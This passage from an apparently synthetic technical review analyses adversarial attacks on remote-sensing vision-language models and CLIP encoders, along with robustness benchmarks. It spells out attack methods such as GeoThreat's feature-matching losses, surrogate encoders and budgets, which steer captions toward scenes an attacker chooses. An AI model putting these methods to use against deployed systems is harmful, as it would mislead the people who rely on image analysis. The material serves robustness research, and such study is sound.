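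Fine-tuning the whole encoder gave little protection. After Lei and colleagues fine-tuned six encoders on the downstream dataset STL10, the attack still succeeded on 84% of images for one encoder and at least 99% for the other five. Zhou and colleagues also found that AdvEncoder remained effective after full fine-tuning. The explanation in the targeted study is that a converged encoder changes little when a user adapts it. That is plausible for STL10, which mostly shows the same kinds of animals and vehicles as CIFAR10. Moving from photographs to satellite images is a larger step and may alter the weights enough to weaken the attack, particularly if the user adds infrared bands and has to replace the first layer.

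Neither AdvEncoder nor the targeted attack has been tested on overhead imagery. The downstream datasets in the two studies contain everyday objects, animals and traffic signs, and no published experiment appears to apply a targeted downstream-agnostic attack to satellite or aerial images. Adversarial Neuron Manipulation remains the main evidence that this family of attacks works on overhead images, and it covers only untargeted attacks on encoders trained on photographs. The methods need only an encoder's weights and some unlabelled images, so they are not limited to such encoders. An experimenter could run any of them on a published encoder such as DOFA or Prithvi, with the encoder frozen and a new head added. Applying the same perturbations to a victim model with an ImageNet encoder would then show whether they transfer between the two kinds of pretraining.

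## Experiments that attack remote-sensing vision-language models through CLIP

A vision-language model for remote sensing answers questions about an overhead image in ordinary sentences. It usually has an image encoder, a language model, and a small connector that converts the encoder's features into input for the language model. Developers rarely train the encoder from scratch and commonly use CLIP, which an attacker can also download.

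Two papers from July 2026 tested what such an attacker can do. *GeoThreat* computes a separate perturbation for each image to try to make the model describe a different scene of the attacker's choice. It succeeded on more than 70% of image pairs against GeoChat and TEOChat, two chat models for overhead imagery. *AirflowAttack* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) added one fixed pattern to every image and changed about half of the labels that RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP assigned. The GeoThreat result is solid, but the encoders in those two chat models had no specialised training on overhead images. The AirflowAttack result is weaker than its headline rate suggests, because a similar pattern not optimised against the model had most of the same effect.

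### How GeoThreat steers a caption

The attacker picks a target image, such as a car park, and searches for a perturbation that gives the source image, such as a housing estate, the features of the target. The surrogates are five CLIP encoders: ViT-g/14, ViT-H/14, ViT-L/14, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. The letter gives the size of the network, from g (largest) to B (smallest), and the number gives the width in pixels of the square patches into which the network cuts the image. ViT-L/14 therefore turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patch vectors, plus a class token, which is an extra vector that summarises the whole image.

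GeoThreat matches both kinds of vector. For the whole image it minimises

L_whole = 1 − cos(c, c_t)

where c and c_t are the class tokens of the perturbed image and the target. For the patches it minimises

L_patch = 1 − average over selected patches i of cos(z_i, r_i)

where z_i is the vector of patch i in the perturbed image and r_i is a weighted mixture of the target's patch vectors, with most of the weight on those that already resemble z_i.

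The second term uses only half of the patches. To choose them, the method multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class-token similarity with respect to that weight, then combines the products across layers. An attention weight measures how strongly one patch influences another inside the network, so a patch scores highly if the encoder relies on it and more reliance on it would bring the image closer to the target. The attacker minimises L_whole + 0.5 · L_patch, averaged over the five encoders, in 300 steps of 1/255 within a perturbation budget of 16/255. Before each step, the method randomly shuffles blocks of the image so that the perturbation does not depend on one exact layout.

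The paper's ablations suggest that the shuffling matters more than the patch matching, which the paper presents as its main advance on the grounds that overhead images require a model to combine local detail with the wider scene. Against TEOChat, L_whole alone reached a success rate of 66.6%, and adding L_patch raised it to 70.8%. AttackVLM, an earlier method that also matches whole-image features on the same five encoders, reached 38.2%. Against LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose chat model, the three rates were 61.8%, 73.2% and 18.6%. Most of the improvement over AttackVLM therefore comes from something other than the patch term, probably the shuffling together with momentum, which carries part of earlier gradients into each new step. The experiments do not isolate the effect of either. Shuffling is not specific to satellite images, and SSA-CWA, the strongest competing method in almost every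 captioning test, also shuffles blocks.

### What the success rates mean

The captioning test used 500 pairs of images from UCM and SIRI-WHU, and the two images in each pair showed different land cover. The experimenters asked each model for one concise sentence about the perturbed image and one about the target image. A language model scored how similar the two sentences were in meaning, and any score above 0.5 counted as a success.

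The table gives success rates in percent, with UCM images disguised as SIRI-WHU scenes before each slash and the reverse after it. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026), a paper on attacking models for visible and infrared images, identifies the encoders of InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

| Victim | Image encoder | AttackVLM, ViT-L/14 only | AttackVLM, best single encoder | AttackVLM, all five | GeoThreat |
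|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 | 8.0 / 21.8 | 22.0 / 36.6 | 42.0 / 64.8 | 88.0 / 88.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 4.6 / 12.2 | 6.2 / 12.2 | 18.6 / 36.4 | 73.2 / 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Unconfirmed | 10.6 / 19.0 | 25.2 / 33.6 | 36.0 / 51.6 | 78.6 / 83.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Undisclosed | 2.4 / 5.8 | 11.8 / 6.6 | 8.8 / 18.2 | 50.0 / 70.6 |
| GeoChat | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 11.0 / 20.8 | 16.0 / 20.8 | 30.2 / 39.8 | 72.0 / 75.0 |
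| TEOChat | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 8.6 / 13.8 | 23.0 / 36.2 | 38.2 / 54.6 | 70.8 / 72.6 |

Chance does not explain these rates, since the success rate on unperturbed images was 0% for every model, and the average similarity between the two sentences was between 0.08 and 0.17. The test has no random-noise control, but that matters less here than in an untargeted attack, because noise is unlikely to push a caption towards one particular scene. With 500 pairs, each rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the differences between GeoChat, TEOChat and LLaVA-1.5 in the first direction are too small to interpret.

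The 0.5 threshold is more open to question. Two sentences that both mention buildings and roads may be similar enough to pass, and the paper reports no human check of the scores. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* uses a stricter test, counting an attack as successful only if the caption describes the attacker's chosen object as part of the scene. Its best attack succeeded in 30% of captions for visible images and 41% for infrared ones. These figures cannot be used to correct GeoThreat's because they come from a different attack on different images. Still, an attacker who needs a specific object to appear in a report should expect a success rate below 70%.

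The experimenters also tested classification on AID, with ten fixed pairs of source and target classes. They report that GeoChat and TEOChat were more vulnerable than the other models. In captioning, these two remote-sensing models were less vulnerable, with an average attack success rate of 72.6% over both directions, against 81.9% for the three open general-purpose models. One possible reason for the difference is that GeoChat's training included scene classification with a fixed list of labels. A model that reliably answers from the list will turn shifted features into another, wrong label, while a general-purpose model may give an answer that matches no class, which counts as a failed attack.

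### The encoders inside GeoChat and TEOChat

Kuckreja, Danish and colleagues (2023) built *GeoChat* from LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder. They froze the encoder and the connector, and trained only a small set of weights added to the language model, on about 306,000 instructions about overhead images. This changed how the model describes image features but not the features themselves, which still come from OpenAI's training on web images. GeoChat therefore belongs with the models that use general-purpose encoders.

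TEOChat, which compares images of one place over time, was built in a similar way. Irvin, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with Video-LLaVA, a chat model for ordinary pictures and videos. They trained the connector and part of the language model on 554,071 examples, which contain more than 1.2 million images from eight sensors. They also froze a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, so this training did not change it.

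GeoChat and LLaVA-1.5 come close to a controlled comparison because they have the same encoder design and connector and differ mainly in language training and input size. GeoThreat succeeded in 72.0% of attacks on GeoChat and 73.2% on LLaVA-1.5 in one direction, and in 75.0% and 80.8% in the other. Training the language model on overhead images evidently did little to protect it. This would be expected if the weakness lies in the encoder, because when an attack makes the encoder produce the features of a car park from an image of a housing estate, the language model has no other information about the image.

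*GeoThreat* describes its attacks as black-box, but against GeoChat and TEOChat they are closer to grey-box, because one of the five surrogates has at least the same design as the victims' encoder. Even so, AttackVLM computed on that surrogate alone, ViT-L/14, steered GeoChat on only 11.0 and 20.8% of pairs. A likely reason is that AttackVLM adjusts the class token, a summary of the image that GeoChat's language model never receives. GeoChat's connector passes on 1,296 patch vectors, one for each cell of a 36 by 36 grid, and the attack changes these only as a side effect.

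Image size may matter too. GeoChat uses a version of the encoder made for 336-pixel images, and Kuckreja and colleagues extended it to 504 pixels to preserve small objects. GeoThreat's images were 224 pixels wide, so GeoChat presumably enlarged each perturbation by a factor of 2.25 before encoding it. If so, the 72% success rate implies that GeoThreat's perturbations can still work after this much resampling. Nobody had tested this for Adversarial Neuron Manipulation.

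It is unclear from the attack results which CLIP weights TEOChat contains. The best single surrogate against it was ViT-H/14 in both directions, followed by ViT-g/14, with ViT-L/14 well behind. OpenAI never released CLIP encoders in the two larger sizes, so those surrogates must come from another group's training run. This pattern would make sense if the encoder that TEOChat inherited through Video-LLaVA came from a similar run. Irvin and colleagues cite OpenAI's CLIP as the encoder's origin, and comparing the released weights would settle the matter. Either way, the encoder learned from captioned web images.

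GeoThreat's success against InstructBLIP and GPT-5-mini shows that the surrogates do not need to share weights with the target. InstructBLIP was the easiest model to steer, although its encoder, EVA-CLIP, is a separately trained relative of CLIP that was not among the surrogates. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5-mini's encoder, but the attack still succeeded on half of the pairs in one direction and 71% in the other. Newer general-purpose models are probably vulnerable too. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) includes an everyday picture of a butterfly that Claude 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL all describe as a person in bed with cats. But selected examples like this do not give a success rate, and they do not involve overhead images.

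This transfer contrasts sharply with change detection, where Yu and colleagues found that perturbations had little effect on other networks. GeoThreat had eight times their budget, used five surrogates instead of one, and defined its objective on features. Its victims may also have more in common with its surrogates, because models trained to connect pictures with text have to represent much the same concepts. That explanation would not apply to an encoder like Prithvi, which learned from satellite bands without captions, and none of the attacks in this section, including GeoThreat, was tested on such an encoder.

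CLIP is widely used, so an attacker has many possible targets. *An Efficient and Effective Encoder Model for Vision and Language Tasks* (2025) observes that most of the larger systems for matching overhead images with text are CLIP models that were trained further. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), an attack computed using only the image encoder makes a chat model mistake a military tank for an ambulance.

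### AirflowAttack's universal pattern

RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP are a different case from GeoChat, because their developers did train the encoder itself on overhead images. AirflowAttack is aimed at models of this kind as well as at chat models. Its pattern imitates the smooth fluctuations in temperature that moving air produces in a thermal image:

δ = ε · tanh(a·P + 0.6·R) · G

Here P is a fixed airflow template, R is a blurred correction that the attacker learns, a is a learned strength between 0.85 and 1.15, and G is a mask that confines the pattern to places where the template is strong. The attacker learns only a 32 by 32 grid of values for R and the single number a. Su and colleagues optimised them on OpenAI's ViT-B/32 CLIP, which they had first trained further on 48,616 image-caption pairs described as infrared. The objective combines two aims: to lower the probability of the label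 that the model gave the clean image, and to keep the pattern similar to the template. (The loss printed in the main text would, if minimised, make the model more confident in the correct caption. The supplement gives the version that fits the stated purpose.)

The budget is 100/255, more than six times GeoThreat's. This overstates the visible change because the mask leaves much of the image nearly untouched. In the reference run, the average change was 3.4/255 and the largest was 87.6/255. On a small validation set, the average success rate over five CLIP models fell from 42.2% at the full budget to 12.9% at a budget of 20/255.

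An attack counts as a success here if the model's top label changes, whether or not the original label was correct or the new one is wrong. In one example from the supplement, the top label changes from "grey river" to "river", which counts as a success. The model also gave many of the original labels a low probability, some below 4%, and any slight disturbance can change such a label. On the main test of 9,720 images, the attack changed 54.2% of labels on the surrogate, 47.9% on OpenCLIP, 50.6% on RemoteCLIP and 51.7% on GeoRSCLIP, all of which use the ViT-B/32 architecture. It changed 38.3% on OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14.

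Judging how much of this is due to the optimisation requires a comparison with unoptimised patterns of the same size and smoothness. The main comparison uses four imitations of physical disturbances (turbulence, sensor stripes, hot and cold patches, and sensor drift) but no random noise. Su and colleagues argue that unstructured noise addresses a separate question, which they say their ablations cover. Those ablations contain no random noise either, but they include a version without the term that attacks the model, so that the pattern just copies the airflow template. This version changed 39.5% of the surrogate's labels, against 47.9% for the full method. Optimising against the model therefore added about eight points, less than a fifth of the full method's success rate.

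Restricting the pattern to the top of the image still changed 34.6% of the labels. The zero-shot classifier appears to be unstable under almost any smooth disturbance, which is closer to a finding about natural corruption than about adversarial robustness. However, AirflowAttack's pattern was much fainter than the other four disturbances. On the images used to compare answers from Qwen2.5-VL, the average change was about 4/255 for AirflowAttack, 11/255 for turbulence and 19 to 22/255 for the rest. A faint pattern that does as much harm as a strong one is an advantage to an attacker, but a comparison with equally faint noise would have been needed to show how much of that advantage comes from the airflow shape.

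The advantage also largely disappears when the victim has a different encoder design. On ViT-L/14, the type of encoder in GeoChat and TEOChat, AirflowAttack changed labels only 1.4 percentage points more often than turbulence did. The two were also about equally effective against six complete chat models, where AirflowAttack lowered scene-label accuracy by an average of 7.3 points and turbulence lowered it by 7.4. GeoChat's accuracy fell from 24.3% to 19.4% under AirflowAttack and to 19.8% under turbulence. All six models were already poor at the task, scoring between 21% and 35% on clean images.

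Su and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade how much each of five methods degraded Qwen2.5-VL's answers. AirflowAttack came fourth, with a score of 18.0 against 30.1 for turbulence. It came first only after they divided each score by the average change to the image. That ratio matters to an attacker who wants to remain unnoticed, but it does not show whether the optimised pattern causes more errors.

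The paper also reports that the attack can make a model more confident in false thermal evidence. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy at naming infrared cues rose from 86.6 to 94.4% under attack, which the paper attributes to the model mistaking airflow patterns for real temperature gradients. However, accuracy also rose to between 93.9 and 94.1% under each of the four other disturbances, including stripes, which don't resemble airflow. The question suggests several of the cues, such as "high contrast" and "bright structures", so any increase in contrast may make the expected answer easier to give.

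The images may also not be thermal. Su and colleagues took them from five general collections of captioned overhead images, keeping those whose filenames or metadata indicated infrared and dropping those marked as colour. The supplement calls them "infrared-style" images but does not name a thermal sensor, a wavelength or a temperature calibration. The cues in its prompt, such as greyscale intensity and dark regions, would apply to any black-and-white photograph. The experiment is most safely read as a test of CLIP models on greyscale overhead images, and it offers little evidence about images whose pixel values record emitted heat.

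In a smaller diagnostic set, the pattern changed the surrogate's labels for all nine desert images and ten of 11 beach images, but for only two of 19 dense housing images and one of eight storage tank images. Broad, featureless surfaces seem easiest to relabel with a smooth pattern, while repeated buildings and sharp outlines seem to make the label harder to change. The counts are small, but they suggest that this attack threatens the recognition of compact man-made objects less than its average success rate implies.

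### Whether training on overhead images makes CLIP more fragile

The attack succeeded slightly more often on RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP than on OpenCLIP, by 2.7 and 3.8 points. Su and colleagues suggest that pretraining on overhead images "appears to amplify sensitivity" to physically structured patterns. With 9,720 images, the differences are too large to be sampling error, but a simpler explanation is that the pattern was computed on OpenAI's CLIP. RemoteCLIP and probably GeoRSCLIP are derived from CLIP, while OpenCLIP is a separate reproduction trained on other data. A model related to the one used to compute the pattern should be easier to attack, whatever it learned afterwards.

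A fair test of the suggestion would compare RemoteCLIP with its parent model, using a pattern made on a third model such as OpenCLIP. The published comparison cannot do this because the parent is also the surrogate, and the attack changed more of the surrogate's labels than RemoteCLIP's. It is also unclear how the attacked models were trained. Su and colleagues say they ran every model from an "infrared-domain" checkpoint, but their account of computing time lists such training only for the surrogate. If all five models had trained on the same infrared collection, they would be more similar than their names suggest, and the tested RemoteCLIP would differ from the public one.

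The four unoptimised disturbances avoid the problem of ancestry because they were not computed on any model. They show no sign of amplification, changing on average 34.2% of labels on OpenAI's ViT-B/32, 32.2% on OpenCLIP, 32.5% on RemoteCLIP and 31.8% on GeoRSCLIP. Turbulence, the disturbance most like the airflow pattern, changed fewer labels on the two remote-sensing models (28.8% on RemoteCLIP and 30.8% on GeoRSCLIP) than on the other two (about 36%).

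The results by image source are also inconsistent. The attack changed 72.9% of GeoRSCLIP's labels and 62.1% of OpenCLIP's on SkyScript images, but 45.5% and 47.0% on images from RS5M, the collection introduced with GeoRSCLIP. RemoteCLIP was less affected than OpenCLIP on two of the five sources. Among the chat models, the two designed for remote sensing, GeoChat and H2RSVLM, lost the fewest percentage points of scene accuracy.

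An earlier experiment by an overlapping team provides a better comparison. In *From Clouds to Hallucinations*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system retrieves the texts closest to an image from a database and gives them to a chat model as evidence. Their method, CloudWeb, adds artificial cloud and haze to the image. An evolutionary search adjusts only five quantities: weather severity, cloud opacity, haze strength, edge softness and the random seed for the texture. It tries to pull the image's vector towards texts about weather and away from texts about the original scene. The search needs access to the encoder beforehand, so they apparently attacked each victim through its own weights rather than through a common surrogate.

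The table gives the percentage of labels changed by AirflowAttack and, for CloudWeb, the percentage of 700 query images that retrieved weather-related text among their top five results. Before the CloudWeb attack, this percentage was below 1% for every model.

| Encoder | AirflowAttack | Four unoptimised disturbances, average | CloudWeb, optimised | Random-noise clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 38.3 | 28.8 | 39.3 | 15.3 |
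| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 54.2 (surrogate) | 34.2 | 12.9 | 4.3 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 47.9 | 32.2 | 19.9 | 3.6 |
| RemoteCLIP ViT-B/32 | 50.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| GeoRSCLIP ViT-B/32 | 51.7 | 31.8 | 43.3 | 5.6 |

Under CloudWeb, GeoRSCLIP was the most vulnerable of the five encoders and RemoteCLIP the least, so further training on overhead images cannot have the same effect on every encoder. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, whose published version has no such training, was nearly as vulnerable as GeoRSCLIP. Optimisation clearly contributed more here than in AirflowAttack. The rate for GeoRSCLIP was 16.4% when the same kind of artificial weather was used with fixed settings, and optimising the settings raised it to 43.3%. For RemoteCLIP, optimisation added only about two percentage points.

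Some of the 43.3% that CloudWeb counts as success may be correct retrievals, because texts about cloud partly describe an image with cloud painted over it. The harm is the loss of evidence about the ground beneath. Han and colleagues also measured how often the top result changed at all, and found that ordinary blur changed it for 83 to 97% of images, depending on the encoder. This weakens AirflowAttack's finding that its pattern changed the nearest caption for 94 to 99% of images. When many captions are almost equally close to an image, a change in the top result is weak evidence of an attack.

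Han and colleagues passed the false evidence to six chat models, including GeoChat, to test whether it affected the final answer. They used only the 303 queries on which the attack on GeoRSCLIP had succeeded, so the chat models' error rates apply to fewer than half of the original images. An attacker would have to get the wrong text retrieved and then get the chat model to rely on it over the image.

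The contrast between GeoRSCLIP and RemoteCLIP may be due to the vocabulary of their training captions. CloudWeb moves an image towards texts about weather, which should be easier if the encoder has learned to place cloudy and foggy scenes close to such texts. GeoRSCLIP may have seen more captions of that kind than RemoteCLIP, whose additional training set was small. Counting weather terms in the two training sets would be a simple way to check.

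## Benchmarks of blur, haze and noise on Earth-observation models

Most robustness tests of Earth-observation models use fixed procedures to add haze, blur or sensor noise to images, then measure how far accuracy falls. They leave out the tuning that made CloudWeb's clouds so damaging. In REOBench, which covers six tasks, vision-language models lost the least accuracy. One of them was GeoChat, although GeoThreat had made it choose the wrong scene in more than 70% of attempts.

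### Models, corruptions and scores in REOBench

Rotich and Sarkar (2025) observe in *Evaluating the Robustness of Foundation Models for Satellite Imagery* that developers usually demonstrate these models on only one or two tasks, classification and segmentation. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) added object detection, captioning, question answering and visual grounding, in which the model draws a box around an object described in words. Its images are all high-resolution and optical.

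The twelve corruptions fall into three groups. Cloud, haze and brightness changes simulate the effects of the atmosphere and the sun. Two kinds of blur, two kinds of noise, missing stripes and JPEG compression simulate faults in the sensor or the data link. Rotation, scaling and translation simulate platform movement. Li and colleagues left these last three out of the language tasks because they can change the correct answer. Each corruption has five severity levels. Across these levels, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and haze blends the image with 20 to 60% white. The mildest brightness setting leaves the image unchanged.

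The score is the average loss of performance,

Δ = P[ f(x) = y ] − average over corruptions c of P[ f(c(x)) = y ]

where f is the model, x the image and y the correct answer. The table gives the smallest and largest loss in each group of models, in points on the task's own scale.

| Task (measure) | Masked reconstruction | Image-text pairing | With a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene classification (accuracy) | 12.2–29.4 | 5.1–8.3 | 3.9–5.0 |
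| Segmentation (overlap with the true regions) | 8.6–10.4 | 5.2–7.8 | Not tested |
| Object detection (mean average precision) | 5.5–8.5 | 5.5–6.4 | Not tested |
| Captioning (GPT-4o-mini's grade out of 100) | Not tested | Not tested | 1.0–3.9 |
| Question answering (accuracy) | Not tested | Not tested | 0.2–1.6 |
| Visual grounding (share of boxes close enough) | Not tested | Not tested | 2.2–5.6 |

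The first column covers SatMAE, SatMAE++, Scale-MAE and RVSA, plus SATLAS for classification only. The second covers RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP, and the third covers GeoChat and six similar models, though not every model was tested on every task.

These figures come from the preprint, which gives the range of losses as under 1% to over 20%. The abstract of *REOBench* published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gives under 1% to over 25%. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues divide each loss by the model's clean score, so the later percentages do not match the points in the table. They also report that combined corruptions do more damage than single ones and that multispectral models are "still brittle".

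Some of the rankings depend on whether the loss is measured in points or as a percentage of the clean score. In object detection, the smaller GeoRSCLIP lost the fewest points, 5.47, but its clean precision was only 60.2, so it lost 9.1% of its score. SatMAE++ lost 8.8%, although it belongs to the supposedly fragile masked-reconstruction group.

### Why the vision-language models lost less

Li and colleagues suggest that matching images with text teaches an encoder the general meaning of a scene, whereas restoring hidden pixels makes it focus on fine detail that noise and blur destroy. The results fit this explanation best in scene classification, where masked-reconstruction models lost an average of 21.5 points and those that include a language model lost 4.4. In detection, the average losses for masked reconstruction and image-text pairing differ by less than a point.

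However, the two groups differ in more than their training objective. RemoteCLIP, GeoRSCLIP and GeoChat all build on CLIP, so their stability may come from the size and variety of CLIP's training data. Separating the two explanations would require training one architecture on the same images with each objective.

A model that loses little accuracy on corrupted images can still perform poorly on them if it was inaccurate to begin with. GeoChat classified 61.7% of the corrupted scenes correctly, while SATLAS, which lost four times as many points, classified 74.1% correctly. In segmentation, Scale-MAE scored 60.0 on corrupted images, and the best image-text model scored 50.3.

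Loss of accuracy can be a misleading measure of robustness, because a model that does not use the image loses no accuracy when the image is corrupted. LHRS-Bot had the smallest loss in the benchmark, 0.16 points. It answered 35.72% of questions correctly on clean images and exactly 35.72% under seven of the nine corruptions, most likely because its answers hardly depended on the image.

Li and colleagues compared two encoder sizes, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, for RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP. On corrupted images, the larger encoder lost fewer points on average than the smaller one in classification (5.4 against 8.1), but more in segmentation (7.1 against 5.2) and detection (6.3 against 5.5). It was still more accurate on these images in all three tasks. ViT-L/14 also uses much smaller image patches, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

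A model's average score over twelve corruptions hides large differences between them. On the AID scenes, SatMAE lost less than one point to Gaussian blur or noise, but haze cut its accuracy from 72.1% to 28.3%. RVSA fell from 84.6% to 32.5% under noise but lost only seven points to cloud. Motion blur was the most damaging corruption overall, mainly because of its effect on scene classification. In segmentation, it lowered RVSA's score by less than five points, while salt-and-pepper noise lowered it by almost 25. The classification images were half as wide in pixels as the segmentation images, so the same blur covered twice as large a share of their width.

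### Realistic sensor faults

*RSPDBench* (Faruk, Reza and colleagues, 2026) tests models on faults that a sensor such as Sentinel-2 might have. Its severity levels are derived from the published requirements for Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8, whereas those in REOBench, the paper points out, do not correspond to any sensor's specification. Four faults are applied to the data before each model's own preprocessing: loss of resolution, an error in the overall brightness scale (gain), misalignment between the visible and infrared bands, and sensor noise.

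One benchmark covers seven pretrained encoders, including Prithvi-EO-2.0 and DOFA, on five datasets. Only a lightweight head was trained for each encoder, using clean images. At the highest severity, a fourfold reduction in resolution lowered scores by an average of 32.8%, noise by 10.3%, a 15% gain error by 4.6%, and a two-pixel misalignment by 2.1%.

An encoder that withstood one fault was often the most sensitive to another. On a version of the EuroSAT land-cover set, DINOv3-Sat, which was trained on three-band satellite images, lost 81% of its score to reduced resolution and 0.5% to the gain error. RAMEN, which also takes the resolution as an input, lost 16% and 17.5%. On four of the five datasets, the encoders' ranking under one fault was nearly the reverse of their ranking under the other. The median rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite) was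 −0.52. If robustness to reduced resolution does not predict robustness even to a gain error, there is little reason to expect it to predict robustness to an optimised perturbation.

Faruk and colleagues also retrained the heads on degraded images from one of the datasets. The average loss fell from 15.6% to 3.7% for severe noise, and from 52.1% to a still large 19.7% for reduced resolution. They conclude that noise mostly moves the features in directions that a head can learn to ignore, while reduced resolution leaves the head less information. An attacker who knows the head would look for the directions it doesn't ignore, so this kind of retraining may do little against a perturbation computed afterwards.

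### Training a chat model on clouds and careless questions

In *RemoteShield*, Min, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to make a whole chat model more stable. They added synthetic cloud and fog to images and had a language model rewrite the questions as people might ask them, with hesitations, abbreviations or signs of urgency. They then checked the rewrites by hand.

Their training method starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose chat model. Each of about 20,000 training examples has four versions: clean, with a degraded image, with a rewritten question, and with both. The untrained model answers all four several times, and a scoring rule picks the best answer y⁺ and the worst answer y⁻ from the whole pool. Training then minimises

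−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the same probability under the original model, σ is the logistic function and β = 0.1. This raises the probability of the good answer relative to the bad one. Min and colleagues applied the same pair of answers to the clean version and to the version with both changes, so that the model would learn to answer them alike.

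The table gives the percentage of correct answers on clean inputs and, after the arrow, on inputs with both changes.

| Task | GeoChat | Qwen3-VL-8B | RemoteShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene classification | 65.4 → 39.3 | 68.2 → 63.3 | 75.1 → 70.7 |
| Question answering | 81.0 → 49.0 | 71.4 → 58.3 | 89.5 → 86.7 |
| Visual grounding | 25.2 → 7.4 | 54.0 → 49.4 | 68.5 → 64.4 |

In question answering, the training cut the loss from degraded inputs from 13.0 points to 2.8. In the other two tasks, it raised accuracy on clean and degraded inputs by similar amounts and narrowed the gap between them by only half a point, so much of the improvement on degraded inputs came from better performance at the task rather than from robustness.

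RemoteShield and the original model, Qwen3-VL-8B, both lost about 18 points of grounding accuracy when Min and colleagues thickened the clouds in the test images. As the strength of the degradation rose from 0.10 to 0.85, accuracy fell from 68.9 to 50.6% for RemoteShield and from 53.9 to 35.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Min and colleagues describe RemoteShield's decline as more gradual, which is true only as a share of starting accuracy.

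GeoChat lost 26 points here, whereas in REOBench cloud lowered its score by less than one point on scenes from the same dataset, AID. The fog here may have been heavier, but the rewritten questions are a likely cause of much of the drop, because GeoChat's training relied on questions in a few fixed formats. The main comparisons always change the image and the question together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

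RemoteShield also handled one change absent from its training, the replacement of some Latin letters in the question with identical-looking Cyrillic ones. An adversary might use this trick, but nobody optimised it against the model. Min and colleagues also did not search for the most harmful cloud, so their method is not adversarial training, and its effect on an attack such as GeoThreat is unknown.

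### Average-case and worst-case robustness

The benchmarks measure average-case robustness, the expected loss when someone picks a disturbance without regard to the model. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. Its counterpart to the formula for Δ is

Δ_adv = P[ f(x) = y ] − P[ f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

An image counts as correct in the second term only if no perturbation within the budget can change the answer.

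At REOBench's own noise levels, an attack can move the linear score from the first section much further than random noise typically does. An AID image in the benchmark has 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 values. The strongest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.08, or about 20 steps on the 255-step scale. If every weight has size 0.001, this noise typically shifts the score by σ√(Σⱼ wⱼ²) = 0.08 × 0.443 = 0.035. An attacker who can change each value by one step can shift the score by up to ε Σⱼ |wⱼ| = 196.6/255 = 0.77. That is about 22 times the typical shift from noise, although the attack changes each value by only about a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation.

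The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders, because the effect of noise depends on the sum of squared weights and the effect of the attack depends on the sum of their absolute values. For example, if model A uses only 1% of the pixel values, with a weight of 0.02 on each, and model B uses all of them, with a weight of 0.001 on each, then noise changes A's output more than B's, while the attack changes B's more.

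| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical shift from noise, σ = 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| Largest shift from an attack, ε = 8/255 | 1.2 | 6.2 |

Model B is twice as stable as model A under noise, so it would rank higher on a benchmark of random noise, but it is five times as vulnerable to the attack. If both models give an image of an aircraft a score of 2, and any positive score means "aircraft", the noise almost never changes either answer. The attack lowers A's score to 0.8, which is still correct, and B's to −4.2, which is wrong.

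Haze and blur shift neighbouring pixels in related directions, so their effects do not cancel out as those of random noise do. They also change the image much more than most attacks. Haze at 60% moves a mid-grey pixel by 76 steps, while the attacks in the previous sections mostly used budgets of 2 to 16. A model could therefore resist every perturbation of up to 8 steps and still fail in fog. Nor does high accuracy under haze, blur or noise show that a model would resist attacks. If the corruption stays within the attack budget, accuracy under it is only an upper limit on accuracy under attack, because the attacker could have chosen that corruption.

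An adversary limited to one of REOBench's twelve corruptions could still do much more damage than the average drop suggests. For scene classification, the most damaging choice is usually motion blur, which lowers the score of the larger GeoRSCLIP by 26.4 points (against an average of 5.6 across corruptions), VHM by 20.9 (3.9) and RVSA by 61.2 (29.4). An adversary using gradients can choose from far more perturbations, and can pick a different one for each image.

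### Whether the rankings agree

Two studies from the previous section measured both unoptimised and optimised disturbances on the same encoders, and the rankings agree in part. The CloudWeb experiment compared five encoders. In eight of the ten possible pairs, the encoder more sensitive to random-noise clouds was also more sensitive to optimised ones. The most sensitive encoder was OpenAI's ViT-L/14 under random clouds but GeoRSCLIP under optimised ones, which accounts for one of the two exceptions. In AirflowAttack, excluding the surrogate, the order was the same in four of six pairs, but three of the four encoders were within a point of each other under the unoptimised disturbances.

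Some agreement between the rankings is expected because both attacks were restricted to smooth patterns that resemble the corruptions in the comparison. An unrestricted pixel attack might well produce a different ranking. The ranking under natural corruption also depends on the task. In REOBench, with a trained classification head, cloud lowered the score of the smaller GeoRSCLIP model by 0.9 points and that of the smaller RemoteCLIP model by 1.5. In CloudWeb's retrieval test, random clouds affected GeoRSCLIP five times as often as RemoteCLIP.

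The most important comparison would be between masked reconstruction and image-text pairing. It requires attacks on models such as SatMAE and RVSA, fitted with the same heads that Li and colleagues used. If the attacks reversed the ranking, a developer who chose an image-text encoder for its stability in haze would have chosen the model more vulnerable to attack.

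## Evidence on multispectral encoders

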